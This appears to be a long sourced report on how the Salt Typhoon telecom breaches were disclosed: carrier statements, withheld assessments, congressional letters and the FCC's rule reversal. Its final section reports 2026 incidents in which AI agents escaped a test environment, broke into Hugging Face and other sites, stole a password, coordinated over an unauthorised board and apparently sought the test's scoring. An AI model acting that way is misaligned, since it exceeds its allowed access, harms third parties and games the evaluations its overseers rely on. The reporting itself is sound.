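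In the August advisory, the agencies called the hackers' ways into networks "a critical information gap" and asked victims to send details, including the equipment affected, the methods used and the number of people harmed. The FBI had been investigating for more than a year by then. The advisory's list of flaws shows that the agencies knew of some entry points, but they evidently lacked this information for many break-ins. Either the logs no longer existed, or some companies hadn't shared what they knew.

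Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*, relaying an August 2026 Bloomberg report, says the hackers exploited flaws in equipment from the security company Fortinet as well as in Cisco routers. The agencies' advisory a year earlier had mentioned Fortinet firewalls only among devices the hackers might target.

### Why access is hard to prove gone

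Security specialists distinguish containment, which stops intruders from moving further or taking more, from eviction, which removes every means they have of returning. Verizon said in its December statement that it had contained the intrusion, and AT&T said it detected no state hackers "at this time", but neither claimed that eviction was complete.

The intruders are hard to remove partly because the networks are so large. If an engineer needed ten minutes to inspect each of 100,000 routers, the job would take more than 16,000 hours, or about a year for eight people working full time. Software can compare settings much faster, provided the carrier has a reliable record of what they should be. In the December guide, CISA and its partners told companies to store that record centrally and not to rely on the devices themselves. If the only record is on the router, the hackers may have changed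 that too. Even a search that found 99 per cent of 1,000 altered routers would leave ten open to the hackers.

Restoring every router to its proper settings doesn't solve the problem of stolen passwords and network diagrams. The hackers could still get back in with one password that nobody has changed. A clean network may also be connected to a partner's network that is still compromised.

According to the NSA advisory, the hackers often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to look for signs that they had been discovered. The agencies therefore advised companies to work out the full extent of an intrusion first and then remove all of the hackers' access at once, because partial measures could warn them. Action at one company could also lead them to hide better at others.

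This is the best technical argument for official secrecy, and better than the general appeals to national security that officials made in 2024. It explains why investigators might want several carriers to stay quiet until they could all act together. But the hackers keep stealing while the companies prepare, and the agencies acknowledged that defenders had to weigh that damage against the chance of removing the hackers completely. The argument also applies mainly to details the hackers don't already have.

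T-Mobile ended the hackers' access by quickly cutting a cable, but later found that this had left it unable to learn anything about them. At a carrier whose core network the hackers had occupied for months, the same approach could have closed one entrance and prompted them to use another.

### Evidence of later activity

Officials were doubtful from the start that the intruders had been removed. In a July 2025 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, quoted a government warning from December 2024 that it was "impossible" to predict when the intruders would be fully evicted. She also cited a news report from 1 May 2025, four months after the carriers' announcements, that the FBI was still waiting for a signal that the hackers had gone.

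Her later letter to Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), cites Mark Warner's December 2025 warning that the hackers were probably still in American telecom networks. Warner's opinion deserves some weight because he receives classified briefings as vice-chairman of the Intelligence Committee, but the public doesn't know what he based it on or which networks he meant.

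Researchers outside government have supplied more specific evidence. Recorded Future's *RedMike (Salt Typhoon) Exploits Vulnerable Cisco Devices of Global Telecommunications Providers* (2025) describes a campaign against unpatched Cisco devices between December 2024 and January 2025, with victims including the American affiliate of a British telecom company and a provider in South Africa. SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Expands Espionage Campaign, Targets Cisco Routers* (2025) adds that the researchers found seven compromised devices and five affected telecom networks, two of them belonging to unnamed providers in the United States. So the group was breaking into new companies in the same weeks that AT&T and Verizon declared their own networks clear.

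Other reports also suggest that Salt Typhoon remained active. Intel 471's *Salt Typhoon Threat Group* (2025) dates the breach of the satellite company Viasat to early 2025, though that could be when Viasat found the hackers rather than when they got in. The August 2025 advisory lists addresses in use until June 2025. The security blog Breached.company, a weaker source than the others, reports in *Salt Typhoon Expands to Norway* (2026) that Norway's Police Security Service publicly confirmed Salt Typhoon activity there in February 2026. In August 2026, the House inquiry into Chinese carriers linked one of their networks to Salt Typhoon servers, as DiMolfetta reported.

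This evidence makes it very likely that the group remained active well after December 2024. It doesn't show that the hackers were still inside AT&T or Verizon, because most of it concerns other companies. In her letter to Cruz, Cantwell wrote of "mounting evidence" that the hackers were "active and undeterred". The evidence that they were active is strong overall, but for those two carriers it consists of little more than Warner's remark.

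The government may not have had a single agreed list of victims either. Techdirt's *Salt Typhoon Hack Keeps Getting Worse* quotes a June 2025 Nextgov report in which an unnamed person said that several agencies held lists of confirmed or possible victims, and that it was unclear whether the lists matched. The claim that lawyers had told staff at two large carriers not to look for the hackers comes from the same report and rests on one unnamed person. AT&T and Verizon had hired investigators, which is some reason not to assume they were the two carriers.

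### The dispute over the Mandiant assessments

AT&T and Verizon hired Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm, to assess the intrusion and how far they had contained it. Mandiant was probably the unnamed independent firm that Verizon said in December 2024 had confirmed the containment. Mandiant's reports are the most complete evidence known to exist on whether the hackers were gone, and Cantwell spent eight months trying to get them.

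On 12 June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon, John Stankey and Hans Vestberg. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers from AT&T and Verizon on Chinese "Salt Typhoon" Hack* presents the companies' December statements beside the doubts of current and former government experts, who thought a full search might require forensic analysis of tens of thousands of devices. In her letter to AT&T, which the committee also published, she asked for documents by 26 June, including the company's plan for repairing the damage and its assessments of the threat from state hackers. In the same release, she also attacked a Republican plan to auction radio frequencies that the carriers wanted.

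Verizon met with the committee's Democratic staff on 17 June and wrote to Cantwell on 3 July. AT&T replied on the day of the deadline. According to Cantwell, both companies confirmed that Mandiant's assessments existed but refused to provide them and gave no compelling reason for refusing.

On 23 July, Cantwell wrote directly to Mandiant. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she asked the firm to provide by 6 August every report, assessment and analysis it had made for the two carriers in response to the attacks, a list of its recommendations that the carriers had not fully carried out, and records of what the work had cost. She noted that Mandiant had cooperated with congressional inquiries after earlier breaches, and offered to receive any classified material through the Senate's security office.

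Mandiant replied on the deadline but did not hand over the reports. In a footnote to her letter to Cruz, Cantwell writes that AT&T and Verizon had "apparently intervened" to claim attorney-client privilege. She adds that neither company had raised privilege when her staff asked for the reports.

Companies often have outside lawyers commission a security investigation so they can argue that the results are privileged. A company that then shares the report may lose that protection when customers sue. AT&T and Verizon could also reasonably worry about the security of the documents, since a report on weaknesses in a carrier's network would be valuable to the hackers. Cantwell's letter cites a press report that Chinese hackers had broken into the email of congressional committee staff. But by her account the carriers cited privilege, not security.

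In her letter to Cruz, dated 3 February 2026, she asked him to hold a hearing with both chief executives and argued that the companies were "either unwilling or unable" to show that their networks were secure. She answered the claim of privilege by citing a September 2023 letter in which, she said, Cruz himself had recognised that such privileges do not bind Congress. She wrote that 265 million Americans use the two companies' services.

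The companies said almost nothing in public, so the public account of the dispute comes almost entirely from Cantwell. Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) reports that AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment. A Taiwanese summary of Reuters' coverage, 聯合新聞網's *阻鹽颱風文件公開 美參議員指AT&T與威瑞森擋路*, reports that Verizon and Mandiant declined and that AT&T did not immediately respond. Cantwell has published her own letters, but the companies' replies are only on file with her staff, so outsiders cannot check whether she describes their reasons fully.

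Cruz's side neither accepted nor rejected Cantwell's request. A spokesperson said that the committee had discussed Salt Typhoon at its December hearing, "Signal Under Siege", and Broadband Breakfast judged that his office "did not appear receptive". The December hearing was a poor substitute because its expert witnesses could not say what Mandiant had found. Cantwell's letter refers to expert testimony, including that of a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, who was not convinced that carriers would do enough "without a strong verification regime". As the senior member of the minority party, Cantwell could not call the hearing, and she would have needed Cruz or a majority of the committee to compel the documents.

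The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2026) says that the FCC had already voted, along party lines in November 2025, to rescind the security rules it adopted after the hack. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the rules "neither lawful nor effective" and preferred voluntary agreements with the large carriers. Cruz praised the change.

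Cruz later acted on telecom security, though not on the assessments, when he and Warner introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act on 24 September 2026. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* describes a working group of carriers, suppliers and security experts, along with voluntary good practices and an optional certificate. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, also stresses that the practices would be voluntary. There is no public sign that the committee ever questioned the two chief executives or obtained Mandiant's reports.

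### What the private assessments could settle

The published findings are good evidence of how the hackers usually worked. Carriers can use them to find an intrusion, but they don't prove that a particular network is free of intruders. Outside researchers can sometimes spot a compromised router from its traffic, as Recorded Future did, but they can't see every device inside a carrier or which passwords the carrier has changed.

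Mandiant's reports would show how far to trust the carriers' reassurances, though they would not prove that the hackers had gone, since no investigator can search logs that no longer exist. Suppose Mandiant examined 95,000 of one carrier's 100,000 routers, with a year of logs, and only 2,000 of another's, with a month of logs. If it found no hackers in either case, both companies could truthfully announce that an independent firm had found no sign of them, and customers would not know which network had been searched more thoroughly.

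The carriers could close much of that gap by disclosing what share of their equipment Mandiant examined, how far back the logs went, when the firm last saw the hackers and whether the search covered links to other providers. Those facts would help an intruder much less than the full reports would. Cantwell's request for recommendations the carriers had not yet carried out was more sensitive, because the answer could amount to a list of unfixed weaknesses. Her request for the cost of the work was less sensitive, but there is no sign that she got that either.

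An independent inspector could read the full reports and publish only a conclusion, but nobody in the United States clearly has that job. The certificate in the Cruz and Warner bill might come closest to such a review, depending on what it required, but it is optional, so a carrier could avoid examination by not applying.

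## What Congress, lawsuits and leaks brought out later

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks and published its findings until January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members before they could report on Salt Typhoon. Congress, a privacy group and a small transparency organisation have since made public parts of what the board might have covered. They worked slowly, and some of what they found concerns Salt Typhoon only indirectly.

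### The board that never reported

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the board, which was modeled partly on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Congress never gave the board the power to demand documents, so it relied on the voluntary cooperation of the firms it examined.

The board's earlier inquiry into Microsoft gives some idea of what a report on the carriers might have achieved. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's servers, and the board took up the case that August. In April 2024 it published a report detailing Microsoft's mistakes and concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security, though it also had other reasons to act, as the US government is a major customer. No carrier breached by Salt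 Typhoon has had to answer a comparable public account of its failures.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended the terms of everyone serving on the department's advisory committees, including the board. Because the order covered every committee and gave a general reason, the misuse of resources, it is unlikely that anyone closed the board to stop its Salt Typhoon inquiry. Nobody resumed the inquiry afterward.

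No public body is known to have replaced the board. Starks reports that the working group in the Cruz and Warner bill would review its security advice after major incidents. The group would not establish what happened in 2024, however. The FBI, the carriers' consultants and several congressional committees each have part of the information, but none has the board's mandate to assemble and publish it.

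### A breach of the National Guard

In June 2025, analysts at Homeland Security wrote in a memo that from March to December 2024, Salt Typhoon had been inside the network of one state's Army National Guard, a part-time military force that usually answers to the governor. None of the government's public statements on the campaign had mentioned this victim.

According to the memo, the hackers took administrators' passwords, network diagrams and personal data about the Guard's members. They also collected the Guard's traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. In some states the Guard works inside fusion centres, offices where local and federal agencies share intelligence about threats, so the stolen material could have helped the hackers reach police networks too. The analysts added that in 2023 and 2024 the group had stolen 1,462 network configuration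 files belonging to about 70 government bodies and infrastructure companies.

Property of the People, a nonprofit that specialises in government records, obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request and gave it to NBC News. NBC published the story on 15 July 2025, 34 days after the date on the memo and about seven months after the hackers' known access to the Guard had ended. The memo was unclassified, which is probably why the request succeeded so quickly.

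The National Guard Bureau confirmed the breach and said it had not kept the Guard from its missions. Nobody in government named the state. Six weeks later, the NSA and its partners listed military networks among the hackers' targets in their August advisory, and the FBI raised its count of American victims to at least 200. But the agencies had probably been preparing both disclosures for some time.

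The public learned of the breach described in the memo only because an outside group requested the documents. A state's Guard is a government body, so this case does not fully fit the idea that officials readily name government victims and leave only companies to identify themselves. Officials may have thought the state should decide whether to disclose the breach, or the Pentagon may have preferred not to discuss a military network.

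### The phone-network report that CISA withheld

The longest delay involved a report on weaknesses in American phone networks. Independent experts commissioned by CISA completed it in June 2022, more than two years before the public learned of Salt Typhoon. The report concentrated on Signaling System 7 (SS7), a set of rules that phone companies use to pass calls, texts and subscribers' locations to one another. It also covered Diameter, which does a similar job on newer networks.

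SS7 is vulnerable because phone companies trust one another's messages. Suppose a customer of an American carrier lands in Paris. The French network sends her home carrier a message that her phone is in France, and the home carrier starts sending her texts there. SS7 has no built-in way to check that the message is true. An attacker with a rented or hacked connection to any phone company on the system can send the same message about a phone that never left Virginia and receive its texts, including login codes from a bank. Attackers can use other messages to locate a phone. Carriers can filter out suspicious requests, but each has to do so for itself.

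Reuters quotes the experts as saying that the networks were in a "perilous and untenable situation" and that connections with foreign carriers could give attackers "trusted" access. EPIC's *US knew of ‘perilous’ telco vulnerabilities years before Salt Typhoon hacks* reproduces a passage from Politico's coverage in which the experts identified the largest threat as unlawfully acquired data combined with malicious access to American networks. This fairly describes what Salt Typhoon was building up, though the experts were writing mainly about a different way into the networks.

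The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group, eventually obtained the report. EPIC (2024) explained its request by noting that phones on upgraded networks may still fall back on SS7 for calls and texts, and it cited an estimate that attackers could intercept nine in ten texts.

| Date | Event | Months after the report |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The experts complete the report | 0 |
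| Autumn 2023 | Staff of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, read it | About 16 |
| 12 March 2024 | EPIC files a freedom-of-information request | 21 |
| 19 November 2024 | Homeland Security sends its final response | 29 |
| June 2025 | EPIC sues CISA in federal court in Washington | 36 |
| July 2025 | The Senate passes Wyden's bill to force publication; CISA says it will release the report | 37 |
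| 12 November 2025 | Wyden and Mark Warner demand its release | 41 |
| 19 November 2026 | EPIC publishes it | 53 |

The Department of Homeland Security (2024) sent its response six days after the FBI and CISA published their second joint statement on Salt Typhoon. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025) treats that response as a denial and also challenges the agency's late answer to EPIC's appeal. CISA therefore refused to publish a report warning about phone networks in the same month that it told the public about the worst known breach of them. Two weeks later, a senior CISA official urged Americans to use encrypted apps. The report, which CISA had had for two and a half years, would have supported that advice.

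In April 2025 Wyden put a hold on Sean Plankey's nomination to run CISA because the agency refused to release the report. A hold lets one senator slow down a confirmation. In July the agency said it intended to release the report "with proper clearance", according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025), and pointed out that the document dated from the Biden administration. The report was still secret in November, and MeriTalk's *Senators Slam CISA for Hiding ‘Shocking’ Telecom Security Report* noted that the House had not voted on Wyden's bill. CISA withheld the report for about 31 months under Biden and 22 under Trump.

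The secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds. The report was unclassified, and CISA had already shared it with federal agencies, members of Congress and their staff, according to EPIC. In their November 2025 letter, Wyden and Warner noted that Homeland Security had described the same kinds of weakness in a public report to Congress more than eight years earlier. Foreign intelligence services had known about SS7 long before most American phone users did. If a page on a particular attack or carrier needed protection, CISA could have removed it and published the rest.

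### Would publication have stopped the hackers?

In 2025, Wyden, whose staff had read the report, pressed for its release. He argued that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress "ample time" to require security standards for phone companies and so prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, a Bloomberg story (Gallagher, 2026), reports that Wyden also said the experts had recommended an overhaul that could have strengthened the networks.

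Gallagher's story also contains the main reply, from two anonymous former officials. Both said the hackers had not used SS7 to get into American carriers, though one, who was familiar with the breaches, said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. Either official may have worked for an agency that Wyden was criticising, but their account fits what investigators published. CISA, Cisco's researchers and the NSA's partners describe stolen passwords and unpatched routers, and none of them identifies SS7 as a way in.

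The reply shows that fixing SS7 would not have kept the hackers out. But Wyden was talking about mandatory security standards for phone companies, which could have covered much more than SS7. In the November 2025 letter, he and Warner blamed carriers for reusing passwords across equipment and for leaving powerful administrator accounts without multi-factor authentication. A law requiring carriers to fix those two faults would have made Salt Typhoon's work harder. It is less clear that a report about SS7 would have led Congress to write such a law. Congress might just as easily have required carriers to filter suspicious SS7 messages without addressing administrator passwords.

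A bigger difficulty is that Congress would have had about a year to hold hearings, pass a law and see carriers comply. The Journal reported that the hackers spent about 18 months in one carrier's wiretap systems. If that period ended by December 2024, they were inside by the middle of 2023, a year after the experts finished the report. Cisco Talos found a network where the hackers had kept access for more than three years, so they entered it before the report existed, though that network may not have been American. Congress passed a law in March 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and by the end of 2025 CISA had still not finished the rule to put it into effect.

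The senators' own letter also weakens the idea that Congress would have acted if only it had been told. Homeland Security's earlier report on phone-network weaknesses was public for years and led to no binding standards. Wyden could answer that the 2022 report was more alarming and more specific, and that a blunt warning from the government's own experts would have been harder to ignore. But the hack itself was a much stronger warning, and more than two years after it was first reported, Congress still has not required carriers to do anything about their security.

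A weaker version of Wyden's claim still holds despite these objections. Earlier publication could have led some carriers to check their defences, and it would have told people that ordinary calls and texts could be intercepted. According to EPIC, attackers were exploiting SS7 when the experts wrote the report and still are. Phone users therefore had a reason to see it whether or not it would have stopped Salt Typhoon.

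### Chinese carriers that stayed behind

The House Select Committee on China investigated three Chinese state-owned carriers that the government thought it had already dealt with. Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC had refused or revoked licences that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom needed to sell certain phone services in the United States. After a hearing in March 2025, the committee asked the three companies for information. They did not cooperate voluntarily, so the committee issued subpoenas, according to its report *Stranger Pings*, published on 4 August 2026.

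Its strongest findings came from the subpoenas and sworn interviews. The FCC's decisions had stopped the companies from selling certain services but had not required them to remove equipment or leave American data centres. DiMolfetta reports that China Mobile's American subsidiary had entries for 39 connection sites in 27 facilities, although one witness described it as "basically a sales team" and managers in Hong Kong approved its orders. A senior engineer at China Telecom's subsidiary said that Huawei had made about a quarter of its American transmission hardware. That subsidiary kept no traffic records of its own, so its staff could not tell whether its parent had changed how data was routed through equipment in the United States.

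China Mobile also acted as a middleman for CloudRadium, a Hong Kong hosting company whose servers have repeatedly turned up in hacking cases. Subpoenaed orders show that China Mobile bought American data-centre space and connections for CloudRadium, including under a four-year contract worth $480,000. The purchases show how a company with a doubtful reputation could get into American facilities through a larger one, though they don't directly involve Salt Typhoon.

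The link to Salt Typhoon rests on internet routing data, which is harder to interpret. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and neighbouring networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. The committee examined routing data for 58 groups of addresses that CISA had linked to Salt Typhoon's servers. The data covered 22 to 25 September 2024, ending on the day the Journal published its first story. China Mobile International's network appeared in the routes to those addresses at least 192 times. The committee concluded that this had helped to keep the hackers' servers reachable. It did not accuse the American subsidiary's staff of knowing about the campaign or taking part, and it acknowledged that the data do not definitively tie the company to the campaign.

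Even that limited conclusion should be treated with caution. The committee checked the routes to 58 groups every eight hours, about 12 times in all, for roughly 700 observations. If each appearance counts once, China Mobile turned up in a little over a quarter of them. A large international carrier appears in routes to many addresses, so the figure would mean more if compared with a count for ordinary servers in the same places, which the committee's account does not give. Each group can also include many customers besides the hackers. The addresses probably came from the August 2025 advisory, whose list spans nearly four years, so Salt Typhoon may not have been using all of them during those few days in September.

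The committee also found nearly 109,000 occasions between January 2018 and May 2025 when networks linked to China or Hong Kong claimed American internet addresses without permission, which can route other people's traffic through the claimant's equipment. It acknowledged that some may have been mistakes. It described September 2024, with 1,305 incidents, as a surge, but the average over the 89 months was about 1,220. China Mobile's networks accounted for 49 incidents that September, against a monthly average of about 47. The monthly totals vary a lot, so the average is only a rough guide, but September 2024, when Salt Typhoon became public, does not stand out in these figures.

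Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and unnamed outside experts checked parts of the routing analysis, so the raw counts are probably sound. It is less clear what the counts show about Salt Typhoon. China's embassy accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to target Chinese companies, and the three carriers did not answer DiMolfetta's detailed questions.

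The committee's own disclosure was also limited. It did not name the American network operators whose traffic China Mobile's network had diverted, and its report has a classified annex. An operator's customers cannot tell from the public text whether the incidents affected them.

Regulators were already working on the same problem when the committee published its report, so the report may have added pressure but did not start that work. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the FCC was drafting an order to ban Chinese-made components from data centres, and in April it had begun considering limits on access to those sites by companies it had already blacklisted. Marc Rogers, the telecom specialist, supported many of the committee's proposals but told DiMolfetta that replacing Chinese equipment on a wide scale was economically unrealistic, comparing it to bulldozing a city and building another.

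### From a binding rule to a voluntary one

In mid-January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted its proposed ruling that the 1994 wiretap law obliges carriers to secure their networks. The ruling took effect at once but did not prescribe particular measures. A companion proposal, which the commission never adopted, would have required carriers to write a plan for managing cyber risk and certify every year that they had one.

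In February, trade groups representing phone, wireless and cable companies asked the commission to reconsider. The chairman, Brendan Carr, announced at the end of October that he intended to reverse the ruling, and the Republican majority withdrew it on 20 November 2025, ten months after it was issued. The majority held that the 1994 law did not give the FCC such broad power.

MeriTalk reports that Wyden and Warner sent a letter on 12 November, eight days before the vote, calling for the FCC to keep mandatory minimum security standards for the industry. They addressed it to the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, not to the FCC.

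Ten months later, Warner sponsored a bill without mandatory standards. It followed the FCC's rollback (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). According to Starks, its working group would sit inside the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's telecom agency. The group would have 18 months after the bill became law to write its good practices and would consider updates every two years. Cruz argued that rigid federal mandates quickly go out of date.

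His objection has some merit, because a rule that lists particular router settings could be obsolete before the first inspection. It is much weaker against basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication, which security specialists recommended long before 2024 and still do. The timetable is also slow. If the bill had become law on 24 September 2026, the day it was introduced, the working group could have taken until March 2028, three and a half years after the Journal's first report, and carriers could then have ignored the result.

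### Did limited disclosure weaken the case for rules?

The limited disclosure may have contributed to the loss of momentum behind telecom security rules. Starks reports that some cyber officials blame public apathy, but people had little reason to care. More than a million customers had their call records stolen and most received no notice, while the government never officially named the breached carriers. Without knowing that their own carrier had lost their records, most had no grounds to complain, switch companies or write to their senators.

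Limited disclosure also left supporters of the FCC's ruling with less evidence to answer Carr, who called it ineffective. A full account of how the hackers entered each network would have helped test his claim by showing how many of the intrusions a basic security requirement could have stopped. The review board or the carriers' own assessments might have provided that account, but the board closed and the assessments stayed private. Supporters had to rely on general descriptions of the hackers' methods and a few details that Neuberger gave reporters while she was campaigning for the rule.

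Still, other causes seem sufficient to explain the reversal. The public knew more about Salt Typhoon when the FCC rescinded its ruling in November 2025 than when it adopted it, thanks to a much fuller advisory, a larger count of victims and the Guard memo. The FCC rescinded the ruling because a Republican majority had replaced a Democratic one. The new majority objected that the 1994 law did not reach that far, and that objection would have been the same if every victim had been notified.

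Federal reluctance to impose security duties on carriers also predates the hack. SC Media UK's *U.S. 'Ill-Prepared' for Salt Typhoon Infiltration*, a summary of a CyberScoop investigation, reports complaints that the government had issued vague warnings beforehand and failed to compel stronger security. CyberScoop also found that some of the world's largest telecom companies first heard of Salt Typhoon from the Journal. Better warnings might have helped those companies defend themselves, but there is little reason to think they would have made the companies welcome regulation.

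The FCC's treatment of Chinese companies suggests that politics mattered more than information. While it was releasing American carriers from a duty to secure their networks, it was moving towards tighter limits on Chinese equipment and Chinese access to data centres. The published evidence on how Salt Typhoon got in points mainly to stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, much of it made by American firms, so the rule the commission dropped addressed the problem more directly than the limits it was considering. But restrictions on Chinese firms have support in both parties, and the government has spent billions of dollars removing Chinese equipment from American networks, while an organised industry opposes security duties for AT&T and Verizon.

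Warner's change of position is consistent with this. He had access to classified briefings, so a lack of information does not explain his move from mandatory standards to voluntary ones. His party was in the minority in the Senate and at the FCC, and he needed a Republican co-sponsor. Wider public knowledge might have made Cruz's voters ask for more, but nobody can show that it would have. Warner called the voluntary bill "a good start".

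## How breaches involving AI companies have become public so far

AI companies have a short record of breaches, and the public has learned of them in several ways. The New York Times revealed one breach more than a year after it happened, and federal agencies gave far more detail about another than they ever gave about any telecom carrier. No foreign government is known to have taken the weights of a leading American model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker.

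### The break-in that OpenAI kept to itself

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. It reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

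OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. According to the Times, they kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so the government had no part in the case during the 15 months between that meeting and the Times's story.

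The first reason is common, since breach notification laws mostly cover personal data rather than a company's technical secrets. OpenAI was also privately held, so the securities rule on material cyber incidents did not apply to it. The second reason is weaker because companies seldom have the intelligence needed to tell a lone hacker from a contractor working for a spy agency, while the FBI often does. By deciding for itself that the hacker was not a spy, OpenAI gave up the check most likely to reveal a mistake, though nothing public suggests it made one.

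After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal political, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. As with Salt Typhoon, the public learned of the breach only because people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper.

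### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The second case became public much faster. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders had been its own AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can run commands and use websites without a person directing each step. The agents had got out of their closed environment during a test of their hacking skills.

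| Date in 2026 | Event | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents use two hijacked user accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers | An outside researcher, in September, though OpenAI says it had already disclosed the event |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, 21 July |
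| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | The three organisations |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement one day after tracing the attack to them. AT&T acknowledged Salt Typhoon 12 weeks after a newspaper named the company as a victim. OpenAI had less reason to wait because the intruder was not a state. OpenAI could shut the agents down itself, and it had no foreign spies to watch or diplomatic accusation to weigh. It also had good reason to expect that Hugging Face's own investigation would lead back to it.

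The first account, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026), gave few details. It reported on 22 July that OpenAI was still investigating what the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident". A day later, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI had declined to comment and that others were asking for more transparency.

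In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR could study what the agents had written to one another, whereas investigators of Salt Typhoon had to infer the hackers' aims from damaged logs.

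In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered the activity of 13 May, which OpenAI had not found, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He and other researchers thought the agents had been mapping or testing Hugging Face's network, but stressed that there was no evidence of a breach. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the pattern matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee".

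OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly flagged activity. Its August report described how the agents stole a user's password in May to open a file related to biology. But the researchers told Reuters that the agents' probing of the site for weaknesses appeared to go beyond what the report described.

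Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, since the attack came about two months later and OpenAI has said that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. But the argument relies on hindsight, because in May nobody outside the company knew what such files meant.

Outsiders found other incidents too, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. OpenAI therefore relied on outsiders to learn part of what its agents had done, even though it had full control of them and strong reasons to find out.

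That finding contradicts The Next Web's claim in August that the company involved had disclosed every incident itself. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, and Meta had reported a similar breach on 5 August. But Hugging Face, the victim, spoke before OpenAI did, and by September Reuters was reporting that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. The Next Web also wrote that no regulator had caught any of the incidents, which seems right.

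The Next Web also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same outside firm, Irregular, to test their models' hacking abilities, a connection that no single company's statement would have shown. Irregular's test environments had stayed connected to the public internet. The firm told Reuters that the Anthropic and Meta incidents came from a badly configured environment and that the models had not escaped from a secure one.

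### What the government did about the agents

Federal agencies said little, and most of the visible response came from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing on 3 August. According to Common Dreams, a group of House Democrats wrote to Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, asking how the incidents happened and whether negligence played a part. In a separate letter to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked for hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI.

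The Republican-controlled House Homeland Security Committee could call a hearing itself. The Democrats could not, so their letters had the same weakness as Cantwell's to AT&T and Verizon. But the developers had already published much more than the carriers. The lawmakers were asking about details and fault, while Cantwell was still trying to learn whether the intruders had left the carriers' networks.

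In another letter, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August, senators wrote that the breached company had relied on a Chinese AI model for its forensic work because American models refused to help. The example suited their argument that American companies need predictable access to American models. If the company ran the Chinese model on its own computers, it did not have to send its evidence to anyone else. But a victim can't tell the public much about an attack until it has analysed it, and the safeguards meant to stop models from helping hackers may have delayed this company's analysis.

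### A government portal in Australia

In a third incident, an intrusion linked to OpenAI reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September.

Without the exact day in August, the report came between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew of the intrusion, and between 72 and 101 days after the intrusion itself. A company may need a week or two to establish what its systems did and whose website was involved, so a delay near 10 days is defensible. Forty days would be hard to defend for a system that serves a national health programme.

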